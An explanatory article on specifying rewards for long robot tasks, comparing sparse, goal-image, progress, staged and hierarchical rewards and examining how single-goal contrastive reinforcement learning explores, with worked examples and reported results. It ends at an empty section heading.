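# Single-goal signals and staged or hierarchical rewards for long tasks

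## How can a long task be turned into a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a way to train an agent (a computer program or robot) by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers use it to train robot arms, game-playing programs and language models.

The reward for a short task is often easy to write. A robot that must flick a switch can earn one point when the light comes on. A task of several hundred actions is harder because the designer must decide whether to reward only the finished result or also the stages on the way to it. Rewarding only the result is simple, but an untrained agent may never reach it and so may never get any feedback. Rewarding stages gives feedback sooner but builds in the designer's assumptions about the route. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces, for example,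 can learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### The drawer task

Suppose a robot arm must open a drawer, put an object inside and close the drawer. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) class this as a strictly ordered task in *RoboLongR*, a system for training robots on tasks with several stages, because the three stages work in no other order. *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a version with two objects, a charger and a block, in which the stages also constrain each other physically. The robot must open the drawer far enough to fit the objects and place them where they will not jam the drawer as it closes.

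The state of the world at each moment is described here by the positions of the arm, the drawer and the object. The agent receives data from its cameras and joint sensors and chooses an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to success, failure or a time limit. The horizon is the number of steps before the task is finished or the episode ends. Chen and colleagues limited episodes to 500 steps.

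The agent learns a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number below one. Discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37.

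The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. For a competent robot, the state in which the drawer is open and the object is in the gripper has a higher value than the starting state, even if neither has earned any reward yet. Many agents learn to estimate value alongside the policy. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes how an actor selects actions, a critic estimates how good they are, and the actor uses the critic's error signal to improve the policy. In such agents, a reward at the end of a long task can influence a decision at its beginning mainly through the critic.

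### Six ways to specify the task

A sparse reward gives the agent the least information. It is 1 when the object is inside the drawer and the drawer is fully closed, and 0 otherwise. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such a reward on a real robot, for drawer opening alone. An extra camera watched a drawer marked with red tape, and the robot received a reward only when that drawer was fully open; opening a different drawer did not count.

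A single-goal signal replaces the reward function with an example of the finished state. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, express the aim as maximising the discounted probability of being in the goal state s\*:

(1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s\*)

When the states are discrete, this is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 for every step the agent is in s\*, so a single-goal signal is formally a sparse reward. In practice it differs because the goal is itself a state, so the agent can learn to reach states it has already visited and use what it learns to reach s\*. Liu and colleagues do this with contrastive learning, which trains the critic to identify which states tend to follow which actions.

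The designer can also supply the goal as a photograph. A goal-image reward measures how close the current view is to the photograph, usually after a neural network has converted both into lists of numbers. This reward is dense because it changes at most steps. But it can be misleading in the drawer task. Chen and colleagues point out that closing an empty drawer produces an image much like the goal. The drawer also starts closed, so opening it, the correct first move, can make the view less like the photograph.

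A progress reward is a learned score, usually from 0 to 1, for how far the agent is through the whole task. The model in *RoboLongR* computes its score from the instruction and the video so far. In the first round of training, the target score at step t of a successful demonstration of length T is (t/T)², so the middle frame gets 0.25. With labels based on elapsed time, nobody has to score the frames by hand. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) object that such labels give little information about what the score should be when a robot gets stuck or undoes its own work.

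Stage rewards are given for completing named parts of a task. *Video2STL* (2026) divides a task into K stages and gives the agent a reward of 1/K each time it reaches a new valid stage. In the drawer task, the agent would get a third of a point each for opening, placing and closing. It also adds a dense term to provide feedback between stage rewards. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) treats opening and closing a drawer as separate tasks, each with a dense reward. In the opening task, the robot is rewarded for bringing its gripper near the handle, then receives twice the fraction by which the drawer is open, and finally gets 5 points once the drawer passes a threshold such as 90% of its range. In the closing task, it is rewarded for every reduction in the open fraction and gets 5 points at the end.

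These two rewards have to be used one at a time, because one is for an open drawer and the other is for shutting it, so their sum would not be a reward for the full drawer task. The system therefore has to record which stage the robot is in and switch rewards accordingly. Zhang and colleagues store a stage number, which advances only after a check that the current stage is complete.

A reward can combine stages with progress. *SARM* (2025) uses stages but outputs a continuous progress curve. It argues that a step-shaped reward generalises badly when attempts move at different speeds.

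A hierarchy of policies can provide the most information. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which a high-level policy takes the current state and the final goal and outputs a subgoal, such as "drawer open". A low-level policy takes the current state and that subgoal and outputs movements. The designer may write the subgoals by hand, or the high-level policy may learn from data to choose them.

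The specifications differ most clearly on attempts that fail. The table lists idealised rewards for four attempts, assuming an accurate progress model and three equal stages.

| Attempt | Sparse reward | Goal-image reward | Progress reward | Stage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing | 0 | Fairly high, since the drawer is closed | Stays at 0 | 0 |
| Opens the drawer and stops | 0 | Falls | Rises to 1/3 | 1/3 |
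| Opens the drawer, closes it empty | 0 | Falls, then recovers | Rises to 1/3, then returns to 0 | 1/3 |
| Completes the task | 1 | Ends at its maximum | Rises to 1 | 1/3, three times |

### Why long horizons are hard

Suppose an untrained robot completes each stage by chance once in 100 tries, once the previous stage is done. It then completes all three stages by chance with probability 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or once in 1,000,000 tries. Under a sparse reward, the robot gets no feedback until that happens. If it can instead master opening, then placing, then closing, it needs about 100 tries for each, or 300 in all. That estimate assumes, optimistically, that one success is enough to master a stage and that a mastered stage never fails again. But a learner a hundred times slower would still need only 30,000 tries.

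Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, found the same multiplication in a video game. To collect the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, take a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Random play earned a reward about once in half a million steps. They also studied a toy problem with N states in a row, where one of two actions leads forward and the other sends the agent back to the start. Random search takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward, while an agent that learns the states one at a time from the end needs on the order of N². For 20 states, that is roughly a million steps compared with 400.

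These figures describe blind search, but some learners do much better with the same information. In each of three simulated robot tasks, Liu and colleagues found that random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes. Their agent, given only a single goal state, first succeeded after about 3,200 to 16,000 episodes on average.

Discounting adds a separate difficulty by shrinking distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 500 steps ahead has a discounted value of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. The critic must represent both this small value and the much larger value just before success, so an error that is negligible near the end of the task can exceed the differences in value between actions at the start. Multiplying every reward by a thousand would not help, because both values would grow by the same factor. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the discounted value to about 0.61, but the critic's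 errors then also shrink more slowly as they spread back through the task.

Those errors can be large. A critic commonly learns by matching its estimate for one state to the reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next, so a mistake about a late state passes to all the earlier ones. Park and colleagues tested this on a task in which the agent had to memorise which of two actions was correct in each of up to 4,096 states. A critic that learned from one step at a time built up much larger errors than one that learned from 64 steps at a time, and the errors grew with distance from the end. On simulated robot tasks, they gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps, so finding a success by chance was mostly no longer a problem. None solved all the tasks. Park and colleagues also blame the policy, because when the goal is far off, the best action depends on it in a complicated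 way.

### Where stage structure can enter

Knowledge of the stages can enter training in four places. One is the reward, which can include points for individual stages, such as the three thirds of a point above.

The division into stages can also be built into the policy. The robot might receive the current stage number along with its camera images, or it might have a high-level policy that sets subgoals. The reward can stay sparse in either case.

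The training schedule can also break a long task into stages. Salimans and Chen left the game's reward unchanged but varied where each episode began. Their agent started near the end of a recorded human demonstration, and the starting point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score. Similarly, a robot learning to put an object in a drawer and close it could start with the object already in the open drawer, so that one push earns the reward, then with the object in its gripper, and finally with the drawer shut. This requires setting up each starting state, which is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real table. Such a schedule can have nearly the same effect as rewarding each stage. *h1* (2025), on training language models to reason over longer horizons, proves for a simplified model that moving from short problems to long ones is equivalent to training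 on the long ones with a reward at each step.

Finally, stages can guide the choice of clips shown to human judges. In some systems, people watch two short clips and pick the better one, and a model learns a reward from their choices. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of clips from the same stage, without anyone writing a reward for any stage. A judge then compares two ways of grasping a drawer handle, rather than a good grasp with a clumsy push on the drawer.

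Many experiments change several of these at once, which makes it hard to say which change did the work. Zhang and colleagues separated two of them on simulated manipulation tasks. They varied whether the reward covered only the current stage or all stages simultaneously, and whether the policy and critic received the stage number. Average success rates were:

| | With stage number | Without stage number |
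|---|---|---|
| Reward for the current stage only | 67.8% | 46.9% |
| Rewards for all stages at once | 42.8% | 40.2% |

Changing the reward alone added 6.7 percentage points and supplying the stage number alone added 2.6, but making both changes added 27.6. Crediting the whole gain to the reward would therefore overstate its separate effect about fourfold. The changes likely interact because, without the stage number, the agent can get different rewards for the same view and can't tell why. On Meta-World, one of the three benchmarks, the stage-by-stage reward without the number did worse than rewarding everything at once. The all-at-once version also lacked the bonus for completing a stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching rewards between stages.

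*RoboLongR* uses stages in the reward, the policy and the schedule. When Chen and colleagues removed the schedule, the success rate fell from 31.8% to 29.8%. Removing it also changed the stage number the policy received at the start of training, so they say the test measures the two effects together.

### Two meanings of "preference"

In work such as *STAIR*, a preference label records a person's judgement of which of two clips is better.

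In active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, an agent's preferences are a probability distribution over states that encodes its goal, with no human judge involved. The agent selects actions partly by how closely the states it predicts match this distribution. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) distinguishes hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, from soft goals, which spread it over several. For the task of putting an object in a drawer and closing it, a hard goal would put nearly all the probability on "object inside, drawer closed".

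The designer can set one preference distribution for the whole episode, which corresponds to a single-goal signal, or a different one for each time step, which creates a chain of subgoals. Torresan and colleagues call the second option goal shaping. Its subgoals change at set times, whereas a stage reward depends on what the robot has completed. If a robot took too long to open the drawer, its preferences would switch to placing the object before the drawer was open.

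## Can an agent learn a long task from a single goal state?

Liu and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to move a block between bins, put a lid on a box and push a peg into a hole. They specified only the finished state, and gave the agent no reward, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on. Their method, single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, appeared in 2024, then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

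They had expected the method to work badly. The critic has no data about the goal until the agent first reaches it, so its estimates for the goal should be meaningless before then. The method also has no explicit mechanism for exploration.

### How the method works

The agent aims to maximise the discounted probability of being in the goal state s\*. Because positions are continuous, a robot almost never reaches s\* exactly, so it would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. Liu and colleagues therefore define the reward for an action as the probability density of s\* at the next step. The agent never receives this reward directly. Its critic learns to estimate the long-run total from records of which states followed which actions.

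The critic consists of two neural networks. One converts the current state s and an action a into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a). The other converts any state g into another list of 64 numbers, ψ(g). The critic's score is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

score(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Training works like a multiple-choice question. The program picks a state and action from the stored attempts, together with a state that came later in the same attempt. That later state is the positive example. The gap between the two is random, with short gaps likelier than long ones. At γ = 0.99 it averages about 100 steps, or less when the attempt ends first. The negative examples are the later states that belong to the other state-action pairs in the same batch of 256. The critic has to pick out the positive, and the InfoNCE loss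 measures how badly it does:

loss = −ln [ exp(score of the positive) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates ]

Suppose the lists have only two entries and the robot is pulling the handle of a closed drawer, with φ = (1, 2). There are three candidates:

| Later state | ψ | Score | exp(score) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open (positive) | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Gripper at the table's edge | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
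| Object on the floor | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. Guessing at random among three candidates would give ln 3, or about 1.10. The next training step pushes the positive's score up with a strength of 0.33 (1 minus its share) and the other two scores down with strengths of 0.24 and 0.09, so the more plausible wrong answer is pushed down more. If the positive's score rose to 3 and the other scores didn't change, its share would be 0.84 and the loss would be 0.17.

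With InfoNCE alone, adding 5 to all three scores would leave every share, and so the loss, unchanged. But the agent has to compare scores for different actions, such as pulling and pushing, and an arbitrary offset that differs between actions could make the worse one look better. Liu and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps the sum of the exponentials close to 1. With a well-trained critic, the score then equals the log of the discounted probability of reaching g after taking action a, minus the log of how common g is in the data. The second term is the same for every action, so the highest-scoring action is the one most likely to lead to g.

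The policy takes a state and a goal and outputs an action. It trains to maximise the average of

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) + α · H

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and α is a weight that adjusts itself during training. In this step g is not just s\*. The program draws it from the states in the stored attempts, so the policy practises reaching all sorts of places the robot has already been.

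This is a form of hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal, so that every failed attempt yields training data. For example, if a robot tries to put a block in the left bin but knocks it into a corner, the attempt is still a good example of how to get a block into that corner.

Earlier contrastive methods already did all of this. They collected data by asking the agent to attempt goals of varying difficulty, which a person usually had to supply. Liu and colleagues changed only that step:

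1. Store 10,000 steps of random behaviour.
2. Run one attempt with the policy's goal set to s\*, and store it.
3. Update the critic and the policy on the stored attempts, using relabelled goals.
4. Return to step 2.

### Results on three arm tasks and a maze

The arm tasks come from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. In the fourth task, a point moves through a spiral maze. States are lists of coordinates, such as the position of the gripper and the height of the lid, which avoids the problems of judging a goal from a photograph. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment five times, with a different random seed each time. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent came close enough to the goal at any step, even if it then moved away.

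| Task | Random attempts (no successes) | Average attempts before the single-goal agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put the lid on the box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move the block to the other bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert the peg | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the goal in the spiral | 400,000 | 11,724 |

All five runs went on to solve each of the arm tasks.

The most informative experiment compared two agents that differed only in the goals they used to collect data. One always pursued a single hard goal, while the other drew its goal for each attempt from a set of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by a person. Liu and colleagues tested both on the hard goal, and the single-goal agent had a considerably higher success rate on all four tasks. When they replaced the hard maze goal with one near the start, both agents learned to reach it every time within 500,000 steps. The single-goal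 agent's advantage seems to depend on the goal being hard to reach.

This comparison doesn't rule out a better curriculum. The second agent drew its goals uniformly throughout training, so it kept practicing easy goals after it had mastered them. A schedule that dropped each goal once the agent could reach it might have done better.

Liu and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, with a sparse reward, a sparse reward with hindsight relabelling, or a dense reward. Another baseline had a high-level policy that proposed imagined subgoals halfway to the goal. These agents rarely reached the goal, although the one with imagined subgoals had some success in the spiral. SAC with relabelling also learned from its failed attempts, so relabelling alone doesn't explain the single-goal agent's success.

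### What the agents learned along the way

Liu and colleagues saved copies of the agents at regular intervals and watched how they behaved. In all three arm tasks, the robot first learned to move its gripper to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. It learned these skills before it first completed the task. Some of its behavior had no obvious use, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over or knocking the peg against the box.

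Judging skills by eye is subjective, but a measurement on the lid task supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues shifted one coordinate at a time and recorded how much φ changed. Earlier in training, φ was more sensitive to the lid's position on the table. Later, it was more sensitive to the lid's height, which the robot can change only once it can lift the lid. The researchers also counted the different positions the object had been in. New positions became rarer as the success rate rose, so the agent explored less once it could do the task.

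Different seeds produced different solutions. In the bin task, one robot pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin. Another grasped the block, lifted it and dropped it gently. A third used either method, depending on whether the block started near the wall. A staged reward for this task would probably have included a stage for grasping, and the robot that flicked the block would have earned nothing for that stage despite finishing the task.

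The agents also coped with some disturbances. Liu and colleagues moved the lid or peg by up to 5 cm in each direction, either at the start of an attempt or partway through. The single-goal agent handled moves at the start well and those partway through less well. In three of the four tests, it beat the agent trained on mixed goals. It could also reach many of the easier goals it had never been given, especially in the lid and peg tasks.

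In another test, Liu and colleagues gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze. The agent appeared to head for the goal, got stuck and left a fair part of the maze unvisited. The method therefore produces a search aimed at one place rather than general exploration of the environment, and that search is of limited use if the designer specified the wrong place.

### Which parts of the method matter

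The single-goal agent might do well because its policy specialises in the one goal used for testing. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained a version of the policy only on s\* in the bin task, with no relabelled goals, and its success rate fell. Specialising helped slightly when the data came from mixed goals, but the resulting agent still did worse than the original single-goal agent. The best results came from always attempting the hard goal and then learning from the attempts as if they had been aimed at many goals.

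Whether it helps to attempt only the hard goal also depends on the form of the critic. Liu and colleagues replaced the inner product with a single network that took the state, action and goal together and output a score. With this critic, attempting only the hard goal gave worse results on the bin and lid tasks than attempting mixed goals. So this rule for collecting data does not improve every goal-reaching algorithm.

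Batch size is a confound in that experiment. The single network used so much memory that Liu and colleagues cut the batch from 256 to 32, so the critic's training compared each right answer with 31 wrong ones instead of 255. The smaller batch could explain some of the drop from the main results. It explains less well why the single-goal agent did worse than the mixed-goal one, since both used the same batch size.

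Liu and colleagues could not explain why the inner product helps. In a follow-up, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the exploration to the critic, which gradually rates places the agent has visited without success as less similar to the goal.

### How long the tasks really are

Each random attempt lasted about 125 steps on the arm tasks (600,000 attempts per task took 75 million steps) and 100 steps in the spiral. Chen and colleagues allowed 500 steps in *RoboLongR*. At γ = 0.99, a reward 125 steps away keeps about 28% of its value, so discounting is much less of a problem in these four tasks than in a 500-step task, although they are very hard to complete by chance.

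The arm tasks are also simple in structure. Each involves moving one object to one place, and unlike the drawer task, none requires the robot to undo part of the goal before achieving the rest.

The method also needs many attempts. If a real robot needed ten seconds for each try at the peg task, it would take about 44 hours to succeed for the first time, not counting the time to put the peg back.

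Later work used longer episodes. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents on ten walking, maze and arm tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. They could run so many steps because of JaxGCRL, a fast simulator and benchmark that *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (2024) introduced and that cuts training time by a factor of up to 22. Wang and colleagues scored each agent by the number of steps it spent near the goal, and compared networks of the usual 4 layers with networks of 64:

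| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walks to a goal | 12.6 | 649 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (U4) | 11.4 | 286 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |
| Arm moves an object between bins (hard version) | 38 | 219 |

In the U4 maze, the robot has to start by walking away from the goal. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic gave high scores along the route to the goal. This is direct evidence that a contrastive critic can represent a path that at first seems to go the wrong way, if the network is deep enough.

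The deep agents outperformed the other goal-reaching methods on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first and the deep agents only caught up. Deeper networks also take longer to train. Training on the basic humanoid task took 11 hours, compared with half an hour for SAC, although on seven tasks the deep agent passed SAC's final score in less time than SAC took. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from depth when the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data and could not explore.

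Wang and colleagues trained their agents on many goals, some of them close to the start, so these results don't show that one distant goal is enough for a task of this length. The results support the contrastive critic, but they do not test the rule of always attempting the hardest goal.

### Whether dense rewards got a fair test

Liu and colleagues' most surprising result is that a contrastive agent with no reward beat SAC with a dense reward. SAC did not learn the arm tasks within about 15 million steps when it used the same learning rate, batch size and network sizes as the contrastive agent. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had solved these tasks with dense rewards, so SAC's failure doesn't show that such rewards are useless for them.

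Liu and colleagues checked their version of SAC by plotting the dense reward it earned, which rose during training. This makes a serious programming error less likely and suggests that the agent was collecting partial rewards without finishing the task. For the spiral, the dense reward was based on the distance to the goal. If this was the straight-line distance, the reward would have drawn the agent towards the nearest wall, and a designer could have written a better one by measuring distance along the corridor.

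*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to teams of agents but leaves the same question open. The agents trained in simulated battles based on the video game StarCraft, and all members of a team shared the goal of bringing the enemies' total health to zero. In four of five battle settings, this method was the only one in the main comparison that ever won, and in the fifth it won about three times as often as the best alternative. The teams first fled and died at the edge of the map. Later they learned to stand still and shoot, and by 2 million steps they had tried several strategies without winning once.

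All the competing methods in these battles received a reward only for winning, though their designers had intended them to receive bonuses for damaging enemies as well. Nimonkar and colleagues withheld the bonuses so that every method had the same information. This makes the comparison a fair test of learning from sparse feedback, but it provides little evidence about whether a designer who can write a dense reward should do so.

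Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*. They work mainly at the company InstaDeep, whereas the three follow-ups above that trained agents on goals share a co-author, Benjamin Eysenbach, with the original work. They combined a contrastive critic and a single fixed goal with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. They compared the result with ordinary PPO trained on each task's dense rewards, using 18 tasks with ten training runs on each.

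The single-goal agent matched or beat the dense-reward agent on 12 of the 18. It did best where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. It matched the dense-reward agent in grid navigation and the StarCraft-like battles, and beat it in Connector, a puzzle in which agents on a grid must each link up with a target. The dense-reward agent did better in tasks with continuous movement, the category that includes robot arms.

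This is a more modest result than Liu and colleagues', and a better guide to what a designer can expect. It still doesn't settle the question for robots, because an older contrastive method built on SAC might have come closer to the dense-reward agent. On single-robot movement tasks, the older method had a normalised score of 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the new algorithm. Osman and colleagues suspect that their value estimates are noisy when actions are continuous, but they have not confirmed this.

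They also made the Connector puzzle harder in steps:

| Grid | Agents | Single goal | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 3 | about 91% | about 91% |
| 10×10 | 10 | 46.2% | 39.3% |
| 15×15 | 23 | 10.7% | 0.6% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that the ordinary critic does worse on larger grids because its errors accumulate over the longer routes, which fits the earlier account of critic errors. But the number of agents rose along with the size of the grid, so the extra difficulty could equally come from coordinating 23 agents. Although the single-goal agent held up better, it still failed almost nine times out of ten on the largest grid.

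### Choosing the goal is also a design decision

A designer who uses a single goal doesn't have to write a reward, but still has to choose the goal. To compare these choices, Osman and colleagues trained agents on seven plausible rewards and seven plausible goals for each of two tasks. Performance varied far more between the rewards than between the goals, and even rough goals worked reasonably well. Some of the variation between rewards was to be expected, because they ranged from feedback at every step to a single reward for success, which is known to be hard to learn from.

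A well-chosen goal can also indicate progress. Nimonkar and colleagues reduced the battlefield to one number, the enemies' total health. A team that lowers this number from 100 to 40 has not won, but relabelling turns its attempt into a successful example of reaching 40, which is on the way to zero. They report that the method still works with less carefully chosen descriptions of the goal, though the choice changes how the agents learn.

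Bastankhah and colleagues reran the single-goal method with eight seeds on several mazes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three places without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The agent learned to solve it with three, four and five disks. This version stored its representations in a table and started with a model of what each move would do, so its task was easier than the robot-arm tasks. In a four-room maze, the agent again explored less well when it attempted random goals than when it always attempted the real one. Bastankhah and colleagues have no guarantee yet of how many attempts the method needs.

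Some tasks can't be specified by a final state. For example, a robot may have to open a drawer, check what is inside and close it again. The drawer ends up as it was at the start, so if the goal describes only the drawer and its contents, the robot can satisfy it by doing nothing.

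## Why does a single goal lead an agent to explore?

Liu and colleagues' agent explored in a directed way before its critic had any data about the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that the critic's scores are useful even when they are poor estimates. A policy that maximises these scores is in effect rewarded for visiting states that resemble the goal, and training lowers that reward for states the agent has visited without finding the goal.

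### The reward inside the critic's score

The critic's score for an action is still φ(s, a) · ψ(g), but Bastankhah and colleagues rescale both lists of numbers to length 1 after every update. They define a state's goal similarity as ψ(s) · ψ(g), which is 1 if ψ(s) and ψ(g) are identical, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

Their first theorem needs an alignment assumption, which is that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average representation of the states that follow:

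φ(s, a) = E[ψ(s_f)]

Here s_f is a later state, and the state t steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ in the average. Substituting this into the critic's score gives

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f)] · ψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f) · ψ(g)]

and writing out the weights gives

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · E[ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g)]

The right-hand side is an expected return in which the reward at each step is the goal similarity of the current state. The constant (1 − γ) doesn't affect which action is best.

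For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent in a corridor can turn left or right. On the left, every state has a goal similarity of 0.2, so turning left scores 0.2. On the right, the first five states have a similarity of 0 and all later ones have 0.8, so turning right scores 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47. The agent turns right and crosses five unrewarding states to reach the better ones.

Bastankhah and colleagues support the alignment assumption with two idealised cases. If the recorded attempts have no states in common, training makes φ(s, a) match the representation of every later state in the same attempt. If the representations spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, φ(s, a) points in the same direction as the average representation of later states but differs in length, which leaves the best action unchanged. In practice, attempts overlap and representations are spread only roughly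 evenly, so the theorem only approximates an actual training run.

### Why similarity falls on failed paths

Untrained representations are nearly identical, so at first every state looks like the goal. The second theorem applies to a region that does not contain the goal, where every state's representation is the same multiple c of the goal's representation ψ(g), plus its own random noise. With a large enough batch and small enough steps, contrastive updates very probably shrink c to zero, which also brings each state's similarity to the goal to zero.

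This happens because the shared component adds the same amount to each of the critic's scores, which leaves the InfoNCE loss unchanged. Each update therefore lengthens only the parts of the representation that match a state with its own future. Rescaling the representation to length 1 then shrinks every part, including the shared component.

Suppose a representation has a component of 0.8 along the goal's direction and 0.6 in other directions, so its length is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. If an update raises the 0.6 to 0.7, the length becomes √(0.64 + 0.49), or about 1.06. Dividing by this length reduces the goal component to 0.75. A second update of the same size reduces it to 0.70.

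The process reverses once an attempt reaches the goal. The goal becomes a positive example for the states that came before it, so updates pull those states' representations towards ψ(g). This leaves a trail of states from the start to the goal whose representations are highly similar to ψ(g). Bastankhah and colleagues observed such trails in their experiments and found that agents followed them consistently, but they have not proved that the alignment along the trail becomes complete.

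### Four rooms, episode by episode

One test environment is a maze of four rooms joined by doorways. The table-based version stores 16 numbers for each square. The agent moves with some randomness, but usually goes to the neighbouring square with the highest goal similarity.

Suppose the agent starts in the bottom-left room and the goal is in the top-right one. The similarities below are invented to show the pattern. The last row describes squares on the successful path, except in the top-left room, which the path avoids.

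| Point in training | Bottom left (start) | Top left | Bottom right | Top right (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After exploring the first room | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After exploring the top-left room | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After exploring the bottom-right room | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After reaching the goal repeatedly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

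In the first episode, all the squares look about equally good, so the agent wanders around the room where it started. Training on that episode lowers the similarity of the visited squares to the goal. After enough episodes, the squares beyond a doorway look better than those in the room, so the agent goes through it.

The new room also speeds up the decline in the old one. When its squares enter the data, their representations are still close to the goal's, and the critic can distinguish the two rooms more easily by pushing the old squares' representations further away. The agent therefore keeps moving to new rooms until it enters the top-right room and finds the goal. From then on, the similarity rises along the path it took, and later episodes follow it.

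### Tests of the explanation

Bastankhah and colleagues looked for this reversal in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They compared how often the agent visited each arrangement of the disks with how similar that arrangement was to the goal. The correlation was high at the start, became negative before the agent reached the goal, and turned positive afterwards. This pattern appeared in the three-disk puzzle, which has only 27 arrangements, and also held with four and five disks.

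This version used no neural network, so the effect does not require one, but the representations do seem to be necessary. Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the 16 numbers per state with a lookup table that held a separate similarity for every pair of states, and trained it with the same contrastive loss. With this table, the agent needed about 100 times more samples to find the goal and ended with a low success rate.

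The likely reason is that the lookup table's entries can't influence one another. When each state is represented by a list of numbers, learning to tell two ordinary states apart also changes how similar both are to the goal. In the lookup table, a state's similarity to the goal changes only when the goal appears in the training data, which can't happen until the agent finds it. The lookup table also has no lists to rescale to length 1, so the test removes two parts of the mechanism at once.

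In another test, Bastankhah and colleagues gave the agent an imaginary goal, a random list of numbers that matched no square in the four-room maze. The squares' representations began close to this list and drifted until they were orthogonal to it, as the second theorem predicts. Representations in the bottom-left room, where the agent started, drifted first, and those in the top-right room drifted last. The agent eventually covered the whole maze and then wandered at random. But in Liu and colleagues' test with an unreachable goal, the agent got stuck and left part of the maze unvisited. Their agent used neural networks, which may have lowered the similarity to the goal of places it had never visited.

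A variation on this test helps to explain why practising on random goals worked less well. Small patches in two of the rooms started with representations orthogonal to the imaginary goal. An agent that always pursued the one goal avoided these patches, and the squares it visited kept becoming less similar to the goal. An agent that pursued a new random goal in each episode also visited the patches. The critic then had to distinguish the other squares from the patches, which stopped those squares' similarity to the goal from falling to zero. This agent often became trapped in small areas where the similarity was slightly higher.

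These experiments show that similarity and behaviour change together, but not that similarity drives behaviour. To test whether it does, Bastankhah and colleagues manually changed the representations of a neural-network agent in a maze with continuous movement. They fixed the representation of a patch in the top-right room to match the goal's. The agent visited that room much more often, and it frequently detoured through the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. They then gave all the states in one room the opposite of the goal's representation. The agent avoided that room during training and afterwards, and found other routes to the goal.

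They also moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal at several points in training. The agent headed for the nearest area of high similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. Together, these interventions are the best evidence for the first theorem. The table-based agent is a weaker test of the theorem because it compares only neighbouring squares and doesn't add up similarities along a path.

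The evidence from robot arms is only observational. In the task of moving a block between bins, the gripper went to areas of high similarity, then moved to new areas after the similarity there fell.

### Comparison with R-MAX

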